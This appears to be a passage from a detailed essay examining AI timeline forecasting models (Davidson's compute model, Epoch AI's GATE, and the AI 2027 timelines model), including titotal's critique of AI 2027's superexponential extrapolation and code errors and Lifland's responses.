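| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Widening the gap stretches the whole curve, including the part below 20%, so the first 5% of tasks need about a twelfth of the computation they needed before. When the critic rewrote the program to keep the lower part of the curve fixed, wake-up no longer came earlier.

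The choice of curve also affects the arrival date. In another test, the critic assumed that an AI able to do 20% of tasks would need only a simple trick to do the rest, making the gap close to zero on a logarithmic scale. This brought full automation forward by a little over a year in Davidson's version and by 3.4 years in the rewritten one. None of the published tests would have revealed this difference, because they varied the inputs but not how the curve was constructed.

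### How 2040 became 2030

People often give the model's forecast as 2040, the result of a single run with the best-guess inputs, instead of 2043, the Monte Carlo median. Davidson's report gives 2044 for such a run, but assuming that AI can make up for less training by using more computing power when it runs brings the date forward by about five years.

By 2025 the usual figure was about 2030. The AI Futures Project, whose own models borrow from Davidson's, has attributed the change once to new data on computation and algorithms and once to the correction of an error in key parameters. The update behind it, from early 2025, made two changes to the inputs:

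| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The first change raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to Epoch AI's estimate of about 12-fold. Some of the increase reflects new information, since companies increased their spending rapidly after Davidson's report came out. But some of it corrects a poor judgement by Davidson, who had followed Cotra in assuming slower software progress than most measurements available in 2023 showed, while noting that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

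The second change has a larger effect and is less clearly either new data or a correction. The update assumed that the best systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Following Davidson's curve from there gives a requirement of 2 × 10^32 operations for full automation, 5,000 times lower than the original. Test results and interviews with researchers suggested that AI could do some of this work, but the update notes that the percentage is hard to establish. Its pessimistic scenario starts from 1%, uses a wider gap, and gives a requirement of 10^35.

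The 2030 forecast averages scenarios that put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The first is almost ruled out, since 2026 is nearly over. The scenarios come from a spreadsheet that uses hand-entered growth rates and includes AI's contribution to research only for roughly the last year before full automation. The forecast therefore depends much less on Davidson's feedback loop than on how fast effective compute was already growing and how much further it had to grow.

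### GATE: letting the economy choose the investment

Davidson calls the model's treatment of investment "hacky" because spending follows one fixed path before the wake-up and another after it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) replaces those paths with a model of the whole economy. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input.

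GATE has three parts. The first turns money into effective compute. It uses Jones's equation for both hardware and software, but R is research spending in dollars. Each growth rate also shrinks as the technology approaches a ceiling, falling by half at the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. Building chip capacity faster costs disproportionately more, and existing hardware loses about 30% of its capacity each year. The model also limits total computation to 2 × 10^38 operations a year because of the heat it would release, but this is far above anything companies can now build.

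The second part converts effective compute into automation:

f = f0 + (1 − f0) × log(C/C1) / log(C2/C1)

C is the effective compute behind the best AI, C1 is the level at which automation begins to spread, C2 is the level at which AI can do every task, and f0 is the share of tasks already automated at the start. If C1 is 10^32, C2 is 10^36 and f0 is 5%, an AI with 10^34 operations is halfway between C1 and C2 on a logarithmic scale and can do about 53% of tasks. Using more compute when the AI runs can replace some training. With one plausible setting, a system trained with 10^30 operations and given 100 times as much compute when it runs can do the same tasks as one trained with 10^31. The gap between C1 and C2 comes from Davidson's model and is just as uncertain here.

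The third part uses a CES function to combine people and AI workers across all tasks in the economy, then adds physical capital and resources in fixed supply, such as land. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the path that maximises people's total benefit from consumption, giving less weight to later benefits.

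In GATE, AI speeds up its own development through investment, because the model does not count AI researchers separately. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the resulting AI automates more tasks. GATE's central result is that this cycle can make economic growth accelerate, while the tasks that AI can't yet do hold growth back. With median inputs, the model reaches full automation in 2034.

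That date depends on the assumption that a planner sees the future perfectly, as real investors can't, and invests before the benefits appear. One optional add-on makes investors uncertain about how much computation automation requires, and another makes them undervalue research whose benefits go to others. Either would tend to reduce investment and delay automation. Users can also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or never work again, an assumption that is fixed in Davidson's model. Epoch AI does not present GATE's output as its own forecast, and considers the model more reliable for the general pattern of automation than for particular numbers.

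### When the solver causes the change

GATE is also much harder to compute than Davidson's model, which works forwards one step at a time. In GATE, the best investment today depends on AI's later value, which in turn depends on investment in the years between, so the program has to search for a whole investment path at once. Sometimes the search stops at a path that isn't the best one, and the date and graphs it produces may not look wrong.

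This can make the model appear more sensitive to an input than it is. If a user raises one input slightly and the predicted date of full automation moves by three years, the equations may imply that change, or the search may have found a good path the first time and a poor one the second. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results become unreliable for some ranges of inputs and advises users to check any surprising result by changing the settings slightly and comparing the output.

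The exponential formula responds smoothly to small changes in its inputs. If a 1% change in one of GATE's inputs moved the date by three years and a 2% change moved it back, the solver would be the most likely cause. But a model with a threshold, such as Davidson's wake-up at 6% of tasks, can also produce a sudden jump, even when the program solves it perfectly. Restarting the search from a different initial path can help to separate the two explanations, because a jump caused by a real threshold will remain.

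Numerical errors can also distort a full sensitivity analysis. If the errors vary erratically with the inputs, they add variance to the output, and Sobol's method will attribute much of this added variance to interactions between inputs that may not interact. A smooth response can still be inaccurate, because the search may miss the best path by about the same amount every time.

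## The AI 2027 model: why its starting value hardly mattered

Cotra's and Davidson's models start from an estimate of how much computation a sufficiently capable AI would need. After METR published its time horizons in March 2025, forecasters could start instead from what AI could already do. A month later, the AI Futures Project used the time horizons in a supplement to AI 2027, its scenario in which an AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and superintelligence follows about a year later.

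In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario, co-author Eli Lifland recalls that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The timelines model came later, mainly to explain the team's reasoning, so the scenario's date did not come from it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the model to forecast when a Superhuman Coder will arrive. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

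AI 2027 used two methods to forecast when a Superhuman Coder would arrive. The simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. The second starts from a test of AI research skills and adds an estimate for each ability the test leaves out. Critics concentrated on the simpler method. Lifland gave the second considerably more weight, but one of its steps is a similar extrapolation of time horizons.

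### From 15 minutes to a Superhuman Coder

The extrapolation starts at 15 minutes, which was the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The 4.5-month figure was a compromise between METR's doubling times of 7 months for the period since 2019 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024, and a doubling time of 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark.

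Each run of the simulation then follows one of three paths. The forecasters chose the probability of each path and the horizon at which it ends:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes equally long (exponential) | 45% | 50% |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (superexponential) | 45% | 40% |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last (subexponential) | 10% | 10% |
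| Required horizon, with 80% interval | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Median arrival by this method | 2027 | 2027 |

These are working years of 2,000 hours, so Lifland's threshold is 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's is about 250. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects inside a company could probably automate its coding. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the code beforehand. Jurkovic noted that those people would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform engineers well before its measured horizon reached years. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, yet both median forecasts fall in 2027.

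The model makes three further adjustments. It adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they release. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up research. Lifland's central estimate was that a Superhuman Coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. In the model, algorithms account for half of progress and computation, which AI doesn't speed up, accounts for the other half, so overall progress would be (8.5 + 1)/2, or about 4.8 times as fast. Because of this speed-up, even the "exponential" path grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. The calculations below leave out all three adjustments to show the effect of the doubling rule alone.

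### The finite-time limit

Let T be the length of the first doubling and d the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before. On the superexponential path, T is 4.5 months and d is 0.9, so the second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third 3.6 and so on. The time for n doublings is

T + Td + Td² + … + Td^(n−1)

Multiplying this sum by d and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first, T, and the last, Td^n. Dividing what remains by 1 − d gives

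time for n doublings = T(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

As n grows, d^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/(1 − d), which is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, with the model's central values. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so if the count starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The starting horizon and the threshold do not appear in this limit. They affect only n, which is log2(H*/H0), and n affects the date only through d^n. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived the limit and rearranged the formula to give the horizon at any time. With the central values, it is

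H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where t is in months. Halfway to the limit, the horizon is 24 hours. After 40.5 months it is about 470 working years, and the remaining four and a half months take it to infinity. Past the limit, the formula breaks down. When titotal, a computational physicist, asked it for the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number with a negative real part.

Choosing T and d sets the latest date at which the superexponential path can reach any threshold, before the AI speed-ups and the other adjustments. This doesn't by itself make the curve wrong. As titotal accepts, a modeller could use it as an approximation over a short period, and the program stops extending the horizon once it reaches the threshold.

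### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

An absurd starting value shows how little H0 matters on this path. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, takes another 35.8 doublings, for a total of 52.1. These are the waits in months, with Jurkovic's threshold for comparison:

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
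|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |

With the ten-year threshold, the lower starting value delays the exponential path by more than 13 years and the superexponential path by eight months. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing useful, yet the superexponential path from that start still predicts that AI would replace a company's engineers by the end of 2028.

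Ordinary changes to the starting horizon also have little effect on the superexponential path. Halving the horizon from 15 minutes to 7.5 would add about 25 days, because the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings are very short. The same change would add four and a half months to the exponential path. By contrast, lowering d to 0.85 shortens the wait from 37 months to 28, and raising it to 0.95 lengthens it to 51. Moving d across that range changes the date by almost three times as much as dividing today's horizon by 60 billion.

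A Reddit user ran the whole model with the 15-nanosecond starting value. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035. In Lifland's published version, the most likely year was also 2026, but the median was August 2027, about eight years earlier.

The median moved because Lifland and Jurkovic both gave the superexponential path less than half the weight. A simplified simulation shows the effect, using Lifland's weights, the published range of doubling times and a fixed ten-year threshold, without the adjustments. With a starting value of 15 minutes, the median wait is about 60 months. With 15 nanoseconds, it is about 140 months. Nearly all the superexponential runs still finish within that time, but they make up only 45% of the total, so the other five percentage points needed to reach the median must come from the fastest exponential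 runs, which have to complete 52 doublings of equal length.

If the superexponential path had a weight of 55% instead, with the extra ten points taken from the exponential path, the median from 15 nanoseconds would be 89 months, more than four years earlier. The peak stays early at either weight because the superexponential runs are concentrated in a few years, while the exponential ones are spread over decades. In the full model, short doubling times and AI speed-ups bring that peak forward to 2026.

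The run therefore shows that the early dates, which drew most of the attention, came largely from a path on which current capabilities had almost no effect. It doesn't show that the same was true of the whole forecast.

The early dates also depended on d, which the original program fixed at 0.9 in every superexponential run, although it drew T from a distribution. Lifland told AXRP that the choice was crude and that 0.9 had seemed "roughly reasonable". An update in May 2025 gave d a range. This moved the median by only about a month, but a change in the median is a poor measure of how much d matters, because values above and below 0.9 move the date in opposite directions.

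### The reply: move the whole curve

Lifland first conceded that the behaviour was probably wrong, because he would have given superexponential growth a much lower probability if AI had been that weak. The May update therefore made the probability rise with the horizon instead of fixing it at the start of each run, which delayed the time-horizon method's median by about five months. But the schedule of probabilities starts at the current horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting value still has to extend the schedule by hand, as Lifland and Jurkovic explain.

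In a longer reply that December, Lifland argued that the test is wrong to lower the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. In his view, the doubling time depends on how capable the AI is. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

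With d at 0.9, an AI that starts at 7.5 minutes needs five months for its first doubling. One that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 196 months. The table compares the waits, in months, for a ten-year threshold:

| Starting horizon | Superexponential, first doubling fixed at 4.5 months | Superexponential, whole curve moved | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | 37 | 73 |
| 7.5 minutes | 38 | 42 | 78 |
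| 1 millisecond | 44 | 354 | 162 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 1,949 | 234 |

Once the curve moves, the superexponential path responds even more strongly to the starting value than the exponential one. The last figure, 162 years, is not a credible forecast, since Lifland himself doubts that a one-millisecond horizon means anything. But the reply does explain the absurd result by showing that the starting horizon and the doubling time are linked, and that the Reddit user's test changed only one of them.

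However, the published program didn't contain that link. It drew the doubling time from the same distribution whatever the starting horizon, so the test was accurate about the program even if it misrepresented what the program's authors believed.

The reply also doesn't help with errors in measuring today's horizon. Moving the curve is right when imagining a weaker AI, but not when correcting the measurement of an existing one. Suppose METR's human completion times were systematically wrong, so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was really 7.5 minutes, but the trend still shows horizons doubling every 4.5 months. That doubling time then belongs to an AI with a 7.5-minute horizon, so there is no reason to lengthen it to five months, and the wait is 38 months, not 42.

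Moving the curve doesn't make the forecast respond more to the threshold either. Raising the threshold from ten years to a thousand adds 30 months on the exponential path but only four on the superexponential one. Lifland would accept this, since he thinks someone who can do a hundred-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one. But a sceptic who thinks a Superhuman Coder must be far more capable than the model assumes can hardly change the early dates by raising the threshold, and has to dispute the shape of the curve instead.

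### Whether growth should speed up

Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to the faster doubling in METR's data since 2024, but acknowledged that it rested on few data points. The faster pace could also have been a new exponential trend, or a temporary boost from training AI systems to work through long sequences of steps. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis, puts the doubling time at four months across 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 alone. It still forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but does not rule out growth becoming superexponential.

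The same evidence could also be counted twice. If AI was already helping researchers make faster progress, the model includes that effect in its research speed-up. Using the shorter doubling times as evidence that longer tasks are inherently easier to reach would then add a second acceleration for the same reason.

A single new system was unlikely to show whether the horizon was growing exponentially or superexponentially. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* took its 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential model, because a graph published with AI 2027 showed the horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. But the timelines model did not produce that graph. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the model's central values give 33 minutes for August on the superexponential path and 32 on the exponential one. GPT-5's horizon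 was a little below both, so it could not distinguish between them. Even by December 2026, the two paths reach only about 16 and 6 hours, which are closer together than the two ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

A good fit to past data would not show that a vertical limit exists, meaning a date at which the horizon becomes infinite, either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and could barely tell them apart over the period of the data. In the best fit of the AI 2027 curve, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last, and the horizon became infinite by 2030. The other curve gave a horizon of a few months for that year. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly argues that when AI improves itself, growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a vertical limit, and that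 growth with such a limit is harder to achieve than recent models suggest.

Lifland relies more on an argument about skills. Learning to do five-minute tasks instead of one-minute tasks mostly means acquiring many separate pieces of knowledge. Much longer tasks depend more on planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these skills improves on many tasks at once, and at many points within each task. Doublings should therefore become easier as tasks get longer. With d at 0.9, going from one-month to two-month tasks is about 63% as hard as going from one-day to two-day tasks.

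titotal doubts that this holds even for people. An amateur might finish a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job takes somebody with years of experience. Today's AI systems also learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* finds the argument plausible for people but questions whether it carries over to AI. Employers often use a week-long trial to decide whether to hire someone for years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, so success at short tasks is a much weaker sign of success at long ones for AI than for people.

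The same essay also gives a reason to expect acceleration, which is that an AI that could reliably do a week of real work might not need much more to chain many such weeks into a year. This seems right to me about real work, but METR's tasks look more like work trials. By the time an AI can do a real week's work, its measured horizon might be several months, so the acceleration would start later on METR's scale than the argument suggests. It might also appear first inside AI companies, where projects probably last less than a year and are easier to divide into short pieces.

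### Whether an infinite horizon makes sense

The strongest argument for a vertical limit supposes an AI that is better than the best person at every task. However long a task takes people, this AI would be more likely than they are to succeed, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues made much the same argument in the paper that introduced METR's measure.

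Lifland and Jurkovic were not convinced of this in April 2025. In a footnote, they pointed out that METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it succeeds more often than people do. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI could therefore beat everyone at thousand-year tasks and still succeed at only 40% of them, which would give it a finite 50% horizon.

Lifland later came to think an infinite horizon was the more likely outcome. He imagined human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. If they had a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, but could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success, they would complete it 87% of the time. An AI millions of times faster could succeed at tasks where a single attempt was almost hopeless. The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are generous, because attempts by the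 same programmer tend to fail for the same reasons, and it may be hard to tell whether an attempt at a project that takes decades has succeeded.

Another objection, made by titotal, is that an infinite horizon seems to require an AI that can do anything at all, because a person with an unimaginably long time could accomplish a great deal. This partly misreads the measure. The AI has to do as well as a person who has a thousand years, but it can use a comparable amount of time and computing power and doesn't have to finish in an hour.

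An infinite horizon would be easier to interpret if the horizon compared AI directly with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human professionals, so an AI that is more reliable at every length has an infinite horizon. Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

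*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* has already applied this measure to Claude Opus 4.5, and the figure in its title is equivalent to 3.7 million years of full-time work. But METR's professionals did not have strong incentives to succeed. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. When two success curves run close together, a small change in one can move their crossing point enormously. A horizon defined this way can be infinite even if the AI can't replace a company's engineers.

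*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* raises the more basic problem that the argument assumes the current path leads to superintelligence. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon and the measured trend is exponential, one could equally conclude that the trend won't reach superintelligence unless something changes. The essay also suggests that a superintelligence might have a horizon of millions of years, which exponential growth could eventually reach.

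Even if the horizon must become infinite, growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before that happens. Lifland considers such a sudden change unlikely. He told AXRP that he expects AI systems' success rates to fall less steeply with task length first, as the systems get better at long tasks, which would flatten the curves METR fits to their results. He added that this didn't seem to be happening yet, which is consistent with METR's finding that a curve with the same slope for every AI predicts best.

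Forecasters still disagree widely about how much weight to give superexponential growth. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. Lifland has raised his probability from 45% to 90%. These numbers conflict less directly than they seem to, because Hilton's is about a curve fitted to recent measurements and Lifland's is about how the horizon will grow with effective compute. Lifland relies mostly on the arguments about skills and infinite horizons, and says that past data hardly affect his belief that growth will eventually be superexponential.

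Those arguments don't supply a value for d, which matters greatly in the successor model too. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising d from 0.92 to 1 in that model moves superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027 and have just as good a case. Lifland replied that forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuition in this way until forecasters find a trend and agree on how to extrapolate it. In the April 2025 formula, raising d from 0.9 to 0.981 moves the limit from December 2028 to March 2045. The ten-year horizon would still arrive in July 2030, because with so little acceleration, growth is nearly exponential over the first 16 doublings.

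## The AI 2027 model checked against past data and its own code

Anyone could run the AI 2027 model's equations backwards in 2025, although its forecasts could not yet be checked against events. On 19 June 2025 titotal published a critique based on running the equations backwards and reading the program's code, which is about 300 lines long. titotal had planned to ignore the model and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to write the critique after a video about the AI 2027 scenario drew millions of views.

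### AI that slowed research down

The model represents AI's help with research on algorithms as a multiplier, with 1 as the pace without AI. Lifland's central values were 1.1 at the start of the simulation and 8.5 at the milestone. To get from one to the other, the program used

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x

where x is the share of the required progress that AI developers have made, from 0 at the start to 1 at the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic only ran this forwards. A negative x gives the multiplier for earlier years, and since nothing about 2025 is special, those values should make sense too.

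titotal ran the calculation backwards with Jurkovic's values and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022. That figure is for AI progress as a whole. Half of progress comes from computation, which the model holds at 1, so the multiplier for algorithms alone must have been about 0.2. Taken literally, researchers with the AI tools of 2022 worked at a fifth of the speed they would have managed without them.

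The backcast also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster, and the starting value of 1.1 came from that range. titotal calculated that, for this equation to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier at the milestone could be only 1.17, a 17% speed-up.

titotal blamed the equation. Lifland later traced the problem to a coding mistake. He had meant only AI's contribution, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially:

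multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x

Halfway to the milestone, the program's formula gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06, and the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87.

| Share of the required progress made | Multiplier in the program | Multiplier as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (before the start) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 0.75 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
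| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two formulas agree at the start and at the milestone, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the mistake. Between those points the program always overstates AI's help. If the milestone needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median requirement, the program reaches it in about 31 months and the intended formula in about 39. When Lifland fixed the mistake in the full model, the median moved by nine months, a similar amount.

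Lifland points out that the program stored each multiplier with the 1 already subtracted, which would be strange if he had meant to interpolate the whole number. One reader of the critique had suggested nearly the same fix, keeping human-driven progress constant and letting only the AI-driven part grow. Another reader thought it odd to project a speed-up back in time, because researchers don't use tools that slow them down. That is a good reason to keep the multiplier from falling below 1, but the published formula set no minimum.

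Lifland then tested the corrected formula against six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research. The formula did not match the estimates exactly, but he judged the difference to be within their uncertainty. All six people had worked on the forecast or with the AI Futures Project, and Lifland had set the curve to pass through their combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test therefore shows that the program now reflects what the forecasters believe about the past. Checking whether those beliefs are right would require measuring the speedup itself.

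### What the mistake did to past time horizons

The mistake also distorted the backcast of time horizons. If research was slower in the past, horizons grew more slowly, so the model makes older systems look more capable than they were. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, is 2 seconds. With Lifland's central values, the model gives these horizons for that date:

| | Program as published | Program as intended |
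|---|---|---|
| Exponential path | 0.8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Superexponential path | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |

The exponential path fits better in the published version, as titotal also found with Jurkovic's values, but the superexponential path fits better in the corrected version. The exponential path has a doubling time of 4.5 months, much shorter than the seven months METR found for the whole period since 2019. The spurious slowdown had obscured this difference.

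Lifland called the improved fit largely luck, because nobody had run the backcast before publication, and said that he would have found the mistake if he had run it. He also gives little weight to systems older than GPT-3.5, because METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks. Without those systems, the corrected backcast is weaker evidence about which path is right, since the exponential path fits the results from 2024 onwards better than it did before the correction.

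### Two curves through eleven points

Even if the superexponential curve had fitted past data well, its forecast could still have been wrong. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal's two accelerating curves fit them about equally well. One is the AI 2027 curve without any research speed-up, which starts at a horizon of 9.5 minutes and first doubles in 4.6 months, with each later doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. The other starts at the same horizon and goes through about 2.17t + 0.1t² doublings in t years, so it never becomes infinite.

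| Spring of | AI 2027 curve | Rival curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 2028 | 4 months | 27 hours |
| 2029 | 800 years | 5 weeks |

(The months, weeks and years are working time.) Over five years of data, the curves differ by about a tenth, but four years later they differ by a factor of 8,000.

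titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that would justify it, and worked out when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a Superhuman Coder:

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential path, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
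| The fast growth of 2024–25 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The rival curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these and doesn't consider them equally likely. Some of them fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore certain data points, such as the earliest ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

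titotal thinks that a modeller with 11 data points should fit nothing more complicated than an exponential. titotal counts at least six parameters in the AI 2027 formula, and nine with every adjustment included. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, replies that many of these parameters were not fitted to the data, because the forecasters chose them for other reasons. That answers the charge of overfitting, which happens when a modeller tunes many numbers to match a few observations. But it also means the 11 points did little to constrain the forecast, so its accuracy depends on how good those other reasons were.

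One of the reasons supported the opposite conclusion. In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that companies were releasing systems sooner after training them, and that this made superexponential growth more likely. According to a rumour they cited, GPT-4 came out seven months after its initial training ended, while xAI's Grok 3 took one month. If so, the two systems were completed six months further apart than their release dates suggest, which means that progress was slower than it looked and that shorter release delays explain part of the apparent recent acceleration. Lifland accepted this and marked the argument as mistaken.

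### A benchmark fit that the simulation ignored

The second forecasting method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR on which the reference solutions score 1. Lifland and Jurkovic put the best human performance at about 1.5 and the best AI score at about 0.6. They fitted an S-curve to past AI scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, and got an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027.

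The AI 2027 model had to assume a ceiling for its S-curve, because early data on an S-curve contain very little information about where it will level off. When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling, the fit implied that AI had almost reached the highest score it would ever get, which titotal also thought unlikely. Lifland answered that it makes no sense to accept a ceiling of 0.5 when solutions scoring 1 already exist.

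There was a fair reason to set the ceiling by judgement, but the value was still open to question. Lifland and Jurkovic used 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. METR's own estimates of the highest achievable scores averaged 1.67, which is below the range Lifland and Jurkovic tested. With any ceiling below 1.5, AI would never reach the target in the model.

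When titotal read the code, none of this turned out to matter, because the program contained no RE-Bench scores and no S-curve. It drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had typed in:

| Source | 80% interval for AI matching the best human on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| S-curve fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

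titotal at first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, on the grounds that its authors had left these ranges out. They hadn't. The ranges were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal had been looking at a later summary. titotal apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood", but still thought readers would assume that the fit fed into the simulation. Lifland agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence describing the ranges as informed by the fit but not derived only from it.

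Forecasters may reasonably adjust a fit by judgement, but the explanation Lifland and Jurkovic gave doesn't match both of their adjustments. They wrote that the fit probably overestimated the rate of progress, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. That is a reason to expect a later date than the fit gives, but Jurkovic's range is earlier.

The rest of the method also relied mostly on direct estimates. With Lifland's central values, AI needs about 18 months of progress after the RE-Bench target to reach a sufficient time horizon, and then 24.5 months to close six further gaps, such as working in large codebases and working without automatic feedback. titotal also found that Lifland assumed a three-month doubling time for horizons in one of these gaps, although the superexponential path had them doubling every 1.2 months by then. Lifland conceded that this might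 be true. He also agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, said it was partly a result of time pressure, and left it out of the next model.

### A graph that the model did not produce

The AI 2027 website illustrated its forecast with a curve rising through METR's data points to a Superhuman Coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve hadn't come from the timelines model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it.

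This mattered because people used the graph to judge the forecast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, and Kokotajlo both posted versions with newer AI systems added. Both described the results as consistent with AI 2027's prediction, though Kokotajlo cautioned that it was far too early to tell. Readers could not have known that the prediction on the graph differed from the model's.

Lifland later compared the curve with the simulated histories in which a Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. It was at the edge of that group, with higher horizons in 2025 than the typical history. He also found that a coding mistake had given the curve the wrong shape even for a 15% rule. He apologised and published a corrected graph that includes real model runs, but he thinks titotal exaggerated the problem, because the model's own curve was lower in 2025 and would have made the new systems look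 like stronger evidence for short timelines. He is right about the direction of the error, but the graph also gave critics a prediction to refute that the model had never made, and they used it against the model when GPT-5 fell short of the curve that August.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

The largest correction came from another critic, Peter Johnson, who suggested or inspired all the changes in Lifland's May 2025 update. The original model had not properly accounted for research getting harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. The table shows how each change affected the median of the time-horizon method with Lifland's parameters.

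| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Software research gets harder over time | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth can begin partway through a run | 5 months later |
| Software's initial share of progress becomes uncertain | 3 months later |
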